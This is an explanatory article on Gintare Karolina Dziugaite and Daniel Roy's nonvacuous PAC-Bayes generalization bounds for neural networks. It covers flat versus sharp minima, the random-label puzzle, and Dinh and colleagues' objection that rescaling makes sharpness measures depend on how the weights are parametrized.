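# Gintare Karolina Dziugaite on flat minima, sharpness and generalization

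## The generalization puzzle, flat minima and PAC-Bayes bounds

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in Toronto, where she studies the theory of deep learning, and an adjunct professor at McGill University. According to her profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, she did her PhD at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani and led the Trustworthy AI program at Element AI before joining Google.

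Dziugaite holds that flat minima help to explain why neural networks work on unseen data. A minimum, here, is a setting of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) with low error on the training data. It is flat if the error stays low when the weights change by a fair amount, and sharp if the error climbs quickly. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) starts from the hypothesis that training finds good solutions only where a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. It uses a statistical theorem, the PAC-Bayes bound, to turn that volume into a numerical guarantee. Dziugaite's Cambridge thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (2018), describes this as formalizing the notion of flat minima.

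### The puzzle

Models are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, each computed on a random batch of training examples. The generalization error is a model's error on new data minus its error on the training data. Classical theory ties this gap to how flexible the model is. A model that can fit anything will also fit noise, so its low training error is not evidence that it has learned something.

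Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* how poorly this account fits deep networks. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training image a random class in place of its true one. They then trained with the same settings as before. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test images.

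That last figure comes from a run without regularization, the general name for techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise. Adding two common ones raised the test score only to 89.05%, so regularization helps but does not determine whether the network generalizes. The network fitted the random labels easily, with training time increasing only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a bigger network fitted a million random labels from 1,000 classes with 95.20% accuracy, though Zhang and colleagues had not tuned anything for the purpose.

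The problem remains, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment: deep networks do not form a simple class of models, even in an effective sense, yet they generalize well on natural data.

### Why counting weights does not help

The classical measure of a model class's richness is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way. An error bound based on it holds for any data distribution, but falls below 1 only when there are at least as many examples as the VC dimension. A bound above 1 is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1.

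The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They point out that a first layer with only 72 units makes the bound vacuous, because with 28 by 28 pixels per image it has 56,448 weights, more than the number of training images. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and the best available upper bounds on their VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

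Counting more cleverly would not fix this. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and holds for every data distribution, must cover the random-label run, where the gap was about 90 percentage points. It therefore cannot guarantee a gap much smaller than 90 points for the true-label run either. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure, fails for nearly the same reason. It measures how well a class of models can match random labels, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that these networks can match them almost perfectly.

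An explanation therefore has to use some property of the particular weights that training found. Two candidates are the size of the weights and flatness. Much theory rests on weight size, but when Dziugaite and Roy computed a state-of-the-art bound based on it for a network trained on MNIST, the bound became vacuous before SGD had finished one pass through the data.

### Flatness as a short description

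The idea predates deep learning. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp treated it as a data compression problem in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. A sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network, followed by corrections for the network's mistakes. By the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

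Exact weights take many bits to send. Hinton and van Camp replaced each weight by a bell curve Q, with a mean and a variance, and worked out the cost:

1. The sender uses random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, and encodes it with a distribution P on which both sides agreed beforehand. This costs −log P(w), plus a constant for rounding.
2. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, reruns the learning algorithm and recovers Q. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used.
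3. Those bits have therefore travelled for free, and they earn a refund of −log Q(w), plus the same constant.

The average net length of the message that sends the weights is the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over draws from Q. This is the KL divergence of Q from P, which measures how far Q is from P. A vague weight takes few bits to send as long as Q stays near P, but the noise adds error. A network that tolerates noise in its weights therefore has a short description.

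Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the same point in 1994, without having to choose a good P, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*; the journal version is *Flat Minima* (1997). If a weight can move by 0.1 either way while the error stays tolerable, roughly one decimal place is enough to write it down, whereas a weight that can move by only 0.0001 needs about four. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew a box around the solution, with half-width Δw<sub>i</sub> along weight i, inside which the training error stays below a set tolerance. The number of bits needed is, up to a constant, the sum of −log Δw<sub>i</sub> over all weights, so a bigger box means a shorter description. Their algorithm minimized the training error plus a multiple of this sum.

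In one test, they trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 noisy points. Ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the lowest achievable error rate, while the flat-minimum method ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The difference was clear, though the problem was a toy one. Their theory was less rigorous, because the derivation has to assume that regions of low error on the true relation are not themselves sharp. Dziugaite and Roy point out that Hinton and van Camp did not compute a numerical bound to check whether description length was enough to explain the generalization they saw.

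### Large and small batches

Interest in flatness revived when *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) connected it to a practical problem. Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they often give worse models. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training data, each time until the loss (the smooth measure of error that training minimizes) stopped improving. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss they could find within a small box around the solution, scaled and multiplied by 100.

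| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
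| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Training accuracy was high with both small and large batches, so a failure to fit the data does not explain the pattern. Keskar and colleagues favoured an explanation based on noise. A small batch gives only a rough estimate of which way to move the weights, and this noise knocks them out of narrow valleys but not wide ones. With a large batch, the estimate is more accurate, so the weights settle into whichever valley they reach first.

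Sharp minima and worse test accuracy occurred together in these six cases, but the experiment does not isolate sharpness as the cause. A batch containing a tenth of the data allows only ten weight updates per pass, compared with roughly 200 for CIFAR-10 with batches of 256. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) addressed how to close the gap, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports the finding that the gap came from too few updates rather than from batch size itself, and that adapting the number of updates could eliminate it.

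### Three measures of flatness

Authors have defined "flat" in different ways. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) wrote out the three common definitions to argue that they cannot be applied directly to explain generalization. Let θ be the list of weights at the minimum, L(θ) the training loss there, and ε a small positive number.

Under the **volume** definition, flatness is the volume of the largest connected region around θ in which every setting θ′ satisfies L(θ′) < L(θ) + ε. This is how Dinh and colleagues interpret Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea.

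**Curvature.** The Hessian, ∇²L(θ), is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Sharpness can be measured by the largest eigenvalue, which equals the spectral norm at a minimum, or by the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Higher values mean a sharper minimum.

**Worst rise in a ball.** Let θ′ range over all points within distance ε of θ, and find the one with the highest loss. The sharpness is proportional to

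$$\frac{\max_{\theta'} \left(L(\theta') - L(\theta)\right)}{1 + L(\theta)}.$$

This is a slightly simplified form of the measure Keskar and colleagues used, with a ball in place of their box.

The last two are close relatives. The slope is zero at a minimum, so for small ε the worst rise is about half the largest eigenvalue times ε², and the sharpness is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla^2 L(\theta) \rVert_2 \, \varepsilon^2}{2(1 + L(\theta))}.$$

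For a single weight w with loss aw²/2, all three measures agree. The curvature is a, the worst rise is aε²/2, and the low-loss region has width 2√(2ε/a), which shrinks as a grows.

With millions of weights, these measures of sharpness can give different results. One very steep direction is enough to make the largest eigenvalue and the worst rise large, while the volume depends on all the directions together. This matters in practice because Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

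### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Unlike these measures, PAC-Bayes bounds come with a guarantee about new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The easiest way to understand the bounds is to start with the simpler argument that opens *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021).

If a network is chosen before seeing any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its true error exceeds its training error on m independent examples by at most √(log(1/δ)/2m). This guarantee does not apply to a network chosen because it did well on those examples. If the choice was among M candidates, adding up the M separate chances that the bound fails gives a margin of √(log(M/δ)/2m), where the extra log M accounts for the choice. A neural network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so log M is useless there, and PAC-Bayes bounds replace it with a KL divergence.

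The version that Dziugaite and Roy used goes back to David McAllester in 1999, with a refinement by John Langford and Matthias Seeger in 2001. Fix a distribution P over weights. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent training examples, the following holds for every distribution Q over weights at once:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{e}(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log\frac{m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

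- P is the prior, a distribution over weights that is fixed without looking at the training data.
- Q is the posterior, any distribution over weights chosen after seeing the data. Despite the name, it need not come from Bayes' rule.
- ê(Q) is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and e(Q) is their average error on new data. The theorem is thus about a stochastic neural network, one that draws its weights afresh from Q for each prediction.
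- KL(Q‖P) is the integral of q(w) log(q(w)/p(w)), where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when the two distributions coincide.
- kl, in small letters, is the same divergence for two biased coins: kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
- δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

Dziugaite also states the theorem with log(2m/δ) in place of log(m/δ), which makes a negligible difference at these sample sizes.

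The bound on the true error is the largest e(Q) that satisfies the inequality. If m = 50,000, δ = 0.05, the training error is zero and KL(Q‖P) is 5,000, the right-hand side is about 0.10 and the true error is at most 9.5%. If KL(Q‖P) is instead 100,000, the limit is about 86%, which is worse than random guessing on a two-class task. The bound depends largely on the KL term. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through KL(Q‖P).

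The earlier log M term is a special case of the KL term. If P spreads its probability evenly over M networks and Q puts all of its probability on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is exactly log M. The KL term also has the same form as the message length for noisy weights in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, so the theorem provides a guarantee for what had been a principle about short messages.

The bound can fail if P depends on the training sample. Suppose someone trains a network on random two-class labels until it has memorized them, then puts all the probability in both P and Q on that network. The training error and KL(Q‖P) are both zero, so with the numbers above, the formula would cap the true error at 0.03%, even though it is 50%. The proof requires P to be independent of the sample, just as the simple argument required fixing the network first. P may depend on anything else, such as the architecture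 or the random initial weights. It may even depend on the distribution that generates the data, although in practice nobody knows that distribution.

The more recent *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) also relates volume to generalization. The Gibbs algorithm is an idealized learner that draws its hypothesis at random from a prior, reweighted to make hypotheses with high training error exponentially less likely. With high probability, the generalization error of a single draw decreases with the total prior volume of all hypotheses whose training error is similar or smaller. Maurer presents this as theoretical support for the belief that flat minima help generalization. Applying the result to SGD would require a further argument that SGD behaves similarly to the Gibbs algorithm.

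## Dziugaite and Roy's case that flatness matters through a PAC-Bayes bound

Dziugaite and Roy argue that "in order to explain generalization, we need nonvacuous bounds." If a theory links a property of a network to low test error only through a bound above 1, a network could have that property and still get every new example wrong. In *Deep Neural Networks*, a talk on the joint work, Roy and Džiugaitė (2017) applied this standard to popular accounts of SGD, such as the idea that it approximates Bayesian inference. In their view, a statement of the form "SGD is X" does not explain generalization until someone shows that X implies generalization under real-world conditions.

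This is stricter than common practice. Dziugaite notes in the thesis that researchers usually supported a bound by plotting it beside the estimated generalization error and showing that the two moved together. A nonvacuous bound explains generalization only if it also rests on a property of the trained weights that could plausibly be the reason. Counting mistakes on 10,000 held-out images, for example, gives a much tighter guarantee than any bound in the 2017 paper, but it doesn't show why the network works.

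### Testing the path norm

The main rival explanation was that SGD keeps the weights small in some sense. Dziugaite and Roy tested a version based on the path norm, a measure that Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had proposed for ReLU networks (networks whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). For a network with one hidden layer, the path norm φ is calculated by multiplying the absolute values of the two weights along each path from an input to the output, then adding up the products.

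The bound on the true error has three parts: a training error that also penalizes correct answers with a margin below 1/L, a small term for sampling error, and a complexity term of at most

$$2L \cdot 2^{d}\,\varphi\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2D)}{m}}\;\max_i \lVert x_i\rVert_\infty .$$

Here d is the number of layers, D is the number of inputs, m is the number of training examples, and the last factor is the largest input value. The margin is how far the network's output lies on the correct side of zero. With two layers, 784 pixels scaled to at most 1, and 55,000 images, the complexity term is about 0.093φL, so it exceeds 1 when the path norm φ is more than about 11 times the margin 1/L.

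Dziugaite and Roy gave this bound several advantages. They shrank the random initial weights by a factor of 400, because the usual initialization makes the bound vacuous before training starts. They also picked the best L after seeing the data, without adding the small correction that a valid bound requires. Even so, the bound became vacuous before the training error had fallen noticeably below chance. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew much faster.

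When Dziugaite and Roy penalized the path norm during training, the bound stayed vacuous unless the penalty was so strong that the training error settled at 20% to 30%. Even then, the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing. The experiment is evidence against one family of bounds as they stood in 2017. Dziugaite and Roy say that better bounds may exist under the same or similar assumptions.

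### From one network to a cloud of networks

Their alternative replaces the trained network with a probability distribution over networks near it. If the SGD solution lies in a large region of solutions that are nearly as good, a broad posterior Q over that region can have low training error while staying close to a broad prior P. Both properties lower the PAC-Bayes bound.

Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, had done this on a small scale about fifteen years earlier. They trained networks with two hidden units on 100 cases of a synthetic problem and on 200 cases of ADULT, a public benchmark dataset. For each weight, they searched for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by 5% on the synthetic problem, or 1% on ADULT, while the other weights stayed fixed. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowers accuracy further, so they then rescaled all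 the variances by a common factor to meet the same target. The resulting bounds for the stochastic network were nonvacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bound for an ordinary network. On ADULT, the noise typically raised the true error by only about half a percentage point.

This weight-by-weight search breaks down in large networks, where a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error. Dziugaite and Roy instead adjust all the variances together, using gradient descent on the bound itself:

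1. Draw random initial weights w<sub>0</sub> and train the network with SGD for 20 passes through the data.
2. Let Q be a Gaussian with mean w and a separate variance s<sub>i</sub> for each weight. Start w at the SGD solution.
3. Let P be the Gaussian N(w<sub>0</sub>, λI), which has its mean at the random initialization and the same variance λ for every weight.
4. Adjust w, s and λ for 200,000 steps, drawing fresh noise at each step, to minimize

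$$\breve{e}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + 2\log\!\left(b\log\frac{c}{\lambda}\right) + \log\frac{\pi^2 m}{6\delta}}{2(m-1)}} .$$

5. Estimate the training error of Q from 150,000 random draws, and compute the final bound by inverting kl.

The term ĕ(Q) is the average training loss under noise. It uses the logistic loss, a smooth upper bound on the error rate, because gradient descent cannot minimize a count of mistakes. The square root comes from the inequality 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q‖p), which gives a looser bound than inverting kl but still provides a useful gradient when the bound is far above 1.

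The prior cannot depend on the training data, yet step 4 tunes λ. Dziugaite and Roy therefore round λ to a fixed grid of values, c·exp(−j/b) for whole numbers j, and make the guarantee hold for the entire grid at once. This adds the two logarithmic terms to the bound. With their settings (b = 100, c = 0.1, δ = 0.025) and λ at its starting value of e<sup>−6</sup>, these terms total about 27, while the KL divergence is in the thousands.

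Using w<sub>0</sub> as the mean of P gives much better bounds than using zero, because training preserves some of the arbitrary choices in the initialization, such as which hidden unit computes which function.

Dziugaite writes in her thesis that its core ideas came out of discussions with Roy and Ghahramani, and that each paper's co-authors share the credit for its contributions. Dziugaite and Roy therefore share the credit for the 2017 paper. She also writes that she did all the empirical and theoretical work in the thesis, except for one set of results on data-dependent priors that came from joint work with Roy.

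### The cost of precision and the cost of distance

For two Gaussians of this kind, the KL divergence has a simple formula. Grouping its terms weight by weight gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\frac{s_i}{\lambda} - 1 - \log\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\right) + \frac{\lVert w - w_0\rVert_2^2}{2\lambda} .$$

The sum is a penalty for precision. A weight adds nothing to it if the weight's variance s<sub>i</sub> equals the prior's variance λ, 0.70 if it is a tenth of λ, and 1.81 if it is a hundredth. At a sharp minimum, many weights need small variances to keep the training error low, so the sum is large. The last term is a penalty for the solution's distance from the random initialization.

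The penalties for distance and precision both depend on λ. A large λ reduces the distance penalty, but the weights must then tolerate more noise to avoid the precision penalty. Weights at a flat minimum can tolerate that noise, so flatness allows a large λ and reduces the distance penalty as well.

A quadratic approximation connects the variances to curvature. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, found that the loss around trained networks is close to quadratic over the range of noise that matters. Suppose the loss has curvature h<sub>i</sub> along weight i, so that noise raises the average loss by ½Σs<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>, and suppose the penalty is β times the KL divergence (simpler than the square root above, but with the same trade-off). Setting the derivative with respect to s<sub>i</sub> to zero gives

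$$\frac{1}{s_i} = \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{h_i}{\beta} .$$

Along a flat direction, the curvature h<sub>i</sub> is zero, the best variance is λ, and the weight adds no penalty for precision. Along a sharply curved direction, the best variance is roughly β/h<sub>i</sub>, and the penalty grows with the logarithm of the curvature. The bound therefore depends on the curvature along every weight, whereas the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures curvature only in the sharpest direction.

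### Results on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Each of their PAC-Bayes bounds holds with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, SGD network | Training error, stochastic network | Test error, stochastic network | KL divergence | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
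| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 2 of 600 units | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
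| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

In the first row, the KL divergence is 5,144. Adding the small logarithmic terms and dividing by 54,999 gives about 0.094. The training error under noise is 0.028, so the bound is the largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.094, which is 0.161. The square-root form would have given 0.028 + √(0.094/2), or about 0.245, so inverting kl makes the bound about a third smaller.

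A KL divergence of 5,144 is small for a network with 471,000 weights. Even if the solution had stayed at w<sub>0</sub>, it would allow a tenfold reduction in variance for only about 7,300 weights, or 1.6% of them. Most of the weights must therefore tolerate nearly as much noise as the prior contains.

On true labels, all the bounds are well below the 50% error of random guessing. As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first nonvacuous bounds computed for modern networks with more weights than training examples. The bounds also rise slowly with network size. The largest network has about seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its KL divergence is only 48% higher.

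The KL divergence is 39 times higher in the random-label run, so the method distinguishes a network that learned from one that memorized, which a bound based only on the architecture cannot do.

The figure of 1.352 is the square-root term alone, without the training error. Dziugaite and Roy report it to show that the bound is vacuous. Inverting kl with the same numbers gives about 0.99, which is no more useful. Both values are far above the best available bound for random labels. Setting Q equal to P would have given a KL divergence of zero, a training error of about 50%, and a bound of about 52%. Instead, the optimization stayed near a memorizing solution whose KL divergence is more than five times the information needed to list the 55,000 random labels (about 38,000 in the same units). A high bound from this method can thus reflect a poor search for Q as well as a complicated network.

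On true labels, the bounds are about five to six times the stochastic networks' test error, and Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that the bounds cannot fully explain how well the networks generalize. The bounds also fail to rank the networks correctly. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error after SGD but the second-highest bound of the six. The results support the claim that these networks generalize to some degree, but they cannot explain why one does better than another.

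### How much of the bound comes from flatness

Pitas tested which parts of the method mattered. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with the original ten classes and with the classes merged into five or two. The simplest version gave Q and P the same variance λ for every weight, which makes the penalty for precision exactly zero and leaves only the penalty for distance.

On MNIST, centering the prior P at the random initialization instead of at zero made the bound nonvacuous. Optimizing a separate variance for each weight then improved it little or not at all. On CIFAR-10, every version of the bound was vacuous.

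This weakens the idea that the guarantee comes from a detailed map of flat and steep directions, but flatness still plays a part in the simplest version. With equal variances, the KL divergence is ‖w − w<sub>0</sub>‖²/2λ, and λ can only be as large as the network can tolerate without a big rise in training error. That tolerance is a measure of flatness. The bound needs both a solution near the initialization and a fairly high tolerance to noise, and Roy and Džiugaitė accordingly credit the "size/flatness/location" of minima in their talk.

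The method may also explain why the separate variances failed. Pitas's calculations suggest that the optimization did not find the best variances, and that independent noise on each weight is too restrictive in any case. A richer model of the curvature, which allows correlated noise across weights, gave significantly better bounds for stochastic networks with low to medium training error. Dziugaite also suggests in the thesis that correlated noise could tighten the bound, but notes that a full table of correlations among millions of weights is too large to optimize.

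Another complication is that step 4 moves the mean of Q away from the SGD solution. Pitas objects that this measures the flatness of a different minimum. Dziugaite and Roy had checked how far the mean moved, using a distance that scales each weight by its noise level. None of 10,000 draws from Q was closer to the new mean than the SGD solution was, so they concluded that the solution remained well within the spread of Q.

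That check is weaker than it sounds, because with hundreds of thousands of weights, almost every draw lies at nearly the same large distance from the mean. A solution half a standard deviation from the mean in every weight would pass easily. The check shows that the SGD solution lies within the region the bound covers, but not that a cloud centred on that solution would give a similar bound. Dziugaite and Roy report that they had to let the mean move to get bounds this tight.

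### From the stochastic network to the trained one

The guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from Q, but in practice people use a single network with fixed weights. Even if the average error is at most 16.1%, a small share of the networks could be wrong on every example, and the theorem does not rule out that the SGD network is one of them. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge this limit and suggest that going back to a deterministic network may require additional structure.

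Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, later set out what such a step involves. They relate the learned network ĥ to a surrogate Q, which may be random, and split the generalization error into three differences. Writing L<sub>D</sub> for the error on new data and L<sub>S</sub> for the training error, they use the identity

$$L_D(\hat h) - L_S(\hat h) = [L_D(\hat h) - L_D(Q)] + [L_D(Q) - L_S(Q)] + [L_S(Q) - L_S(\hat h)],$$

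averaged over training sets. In the single run with one layer of 600 units, the measured values are roughly −0.016, 0.006 and 0.027, which add up to the SGD network's generalization error of 0.017. PAC-Bayes controls the middle bracket, and the training data are enough to estimate the last. The missing piece is a proof that the fixed network does no worse on new data than its noisy versions. It did better here, but only the test set shows that. Negrea and colleagues applied their approach to linear regression and to a constructed example, and did not supply the missing proof for the MNIST networks.

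*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) surveys several ways other researchers have tried to close this gap. The gap would close if the loss were a convex function of the weights, because the network at the mean of Q could then never have a higher loss than the average over Q, but neural networks do not satisfy this condition. Some proofs restrict the noise so that it barely changes the network's outputs, and then count only answers with a clear margin as correct. Others give a guarantee for a single random draw from Q rather than for the network at the mean.

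Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive the exact term that must be added when moving from Q to the network at its mean, which is the amount by which noise raises the training loss minus the amount by which it raises the loss on new data. They then bound this term using quantities that measure flatness through the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs, and that shrink as the training set grows. Flatness therefore enters a second time, in the step from the stochastic network to the fixed one. However, the theory requires a smooth loss and smooth networks, so it does not turn the 0.161 into a guarantee for the 2017 networks, which use ReLUs and whose bound concerns a count of mistakes.

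### Easy data and the role of SGD

The experiments use only fully connected networks and one dataset, MNIST simplified to two classes. This task is easy enough that SGD reached a test error below 2% with every architecture. Dziugaite and Roy left harder data and convolutional networks as open questions. In her thesis, Dziugaite adds that the method takes a lot of computation and is difficult to apply to much larger networks.

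Dziugaite and Roy also leave open why SGD ends up in large regions of good solutions. Their bounds show that such regions exist near the solutions SGD found on MNIST, but not that SGD is more likely to reach them than sharper regions, or that it would find them on other problems. They suspect that one condition for finding them may be data with almost no inherent ambiguity, so that the best possible classifier would make hardly any mistakes, but they did not test this.

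## The objection that sharp minima can generalize, and what PAC-Bayes answers

Flatness is a property of a network's weights, but the network's error on new data depends only on the function those weights compute. Dinh and colleagues based their 2017 objection on this difference. In ReLU networks, the kind Dziugaite and Roy trained, infinitely many weight settings compute the same function, and some are far sharper than others.

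### Same predictions, any curvature

Multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. So in a network with one hidden layer, multiplying all the first-layer weights θ<sub>1</sub> by α and dividing all the second-layer weights θ<sub>2</sub> by α leaves every prediction unchanged. This rescaling symmetry also holds in deeper and convolutional networks, and extends to networks with bias terms.

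The smallest example has two weights and computes f(x) = w<sub>2</sub>·relu(w<sub>1</sub>x). With a single training point, x = 1 with target 1, the loss is ½(w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub> − 1)². Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits this point perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function. The Hessian at such a minimum has eigenvalues 0 and w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>². The larger eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1), and about a million at (1000, 0.001).

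Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Rescaling by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². A nonzero Hessian at a minimum has at least one positive diagonal entry, so a suitable α makes both the largest eigenvalue and the trace exceed any chosen number.

Another of their theorems shows that rescaling can sharpen many directions at once, whereas a single steep direction might not matter in an otherwise wide valley. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, some rescaling makes at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large. In Dziugaite and Roy's network with one layer of 600 units, the output layer has 600 weights, so rescaling can sharpen all but 600 of the directions that have any curvature. This bears on the PAC-Bayes argument because the noise each weight can tolerate depends on the curvature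 along that weight.

Measuring the worst rise in loss within a small ball does not avoid the problem. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by at most 0.011. At (0.1, 10), a step of the same length can set w<sub>1</sub> to zero, which makes the output zero for every input and raises the loss by 0.5. Dinh and colleagues did the same in larger networks by shrinking the first layer until the ball includes a point where all of that layer's weights are zero. They could not find a similar problem for a variant by Keskar and colleagues that measures the worst rise only within a random subspace.

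### Infinite volume

The volume measure has a different defect. It makes every minimum equally flat. In the two-weight network, the region where w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.9 and 1.1 is a strip with width 0.2/w<sub>1</sub> at each positive value of w<sub>1</sub>. Its area between w<sub>1</sub> = 1 and w<sub>1</sub> = A is 0.2 log A, which grows without limit as A increases.

For a general network with one hidden layer, the proof starts with a small box of low-loss weight settings around the minimum. Rescaling by a factor α turns this box into another low-loss box, connected to the original by the boxes for intermediate values of α. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, the new box can have arbitrarily large volume. If they have the same number, the volume stays the same, but rescaling repeatedly by a large enough factor gives infinitely many non-overlapping boxes.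 In both cases, the connected low-loss region has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Dinh and colleagues note that the proof extends to deeper ReLU networks.

### Changing the coordinates

The rescaling theorems show that a flat minimum has sharp equivalents, but not that every sharp minimum has flat ones. In the two-weight network, for example, no rescaling brings the largest eigenvalue below 2. A defender of flatness could therefore judge each function by the flattest weights that compute it.

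Dinh and colleagues have a second argument that works in both directions. The weights are only one way to label the functions a network can compute. Suppose new coordinates η describe the same functions through θ = g(η), and let J be the matrix of derivatives of g. At a minimum, the Hessian in the new coordinates is

$$J^{\top}\,\nabla^2 L(\theta)\,J .$$

Stretching the coordinates around a minimum makes it flatter, and compressing them makes it sharper. Dinh and colleagues constructed coordinate changes that act only inside a chosen ball around one minimum. By applying such changes to several minima, they could change the minima's flatness ranking at will.

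Weight normalization, a common training technique, has the same effect. It writes a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖ and trains the length s and the vector v separately. Only the direction of v matters, so multiplying v by 10 changes no prediction but divides the curvature along v by 100. A network that has memorized random labels can therefore be at an arbitrarily flat minimum with respect to v. This challenges the claim that flatness is enough for generalization, whereas the rescaled ReLU networks only challenge the claim that generalization requires flatness.

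Dinh and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion than their title might suggest. They accept that the minima found by standard training tend to be flatter when they generalize well, but argue that flatness cannot explain this unless the parametrization is specified. They suspect that the problem comes from the original description-length argument, which relied on KL divergence. They write that KL divergence is "invariant to change of parameters whereas the notion of 'flatness' is not."

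### What Dziugaite and Roy wrote about symmetries

Both papers appeared in March 2017, and Dziugaite and Roy do not cite Dinh and colleagues. Dinh and colleagues' paper is also missing from the bibliography of Dziugaite's 2018 thesis and from the reference list in her December 2017 slides with Roy, and none of these works contains an explicit reply to the objection. The answers below come from the mathematics of the bound and from what Dziugaite and Roy wrote about symmetries for other reasons.

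They knew about the rescaling symmetry, and they point out in their appendix on the path norm that multiplying one layer by c and the next by 1/c changes neither the network's function nor its path norm. In the two-weight network, the path norm is |w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub>|, which is 1 at every minimum. On MNIST, the bound based on the path norm was vacuous, but the PAC-Bayes bound was not, even though it uses a quantity that rescaling can change. A measure can therefore be invariant to rescaling and still fail to explain generalization.

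### A guarantee in one direction

Under the PAC-Bayes theorem, a certain kind of flatness is sufficient for low error but not necessary. A sharp minimum that generalizes therefore does not contradict the theorem, though the method may fail to give a useful bound for it.

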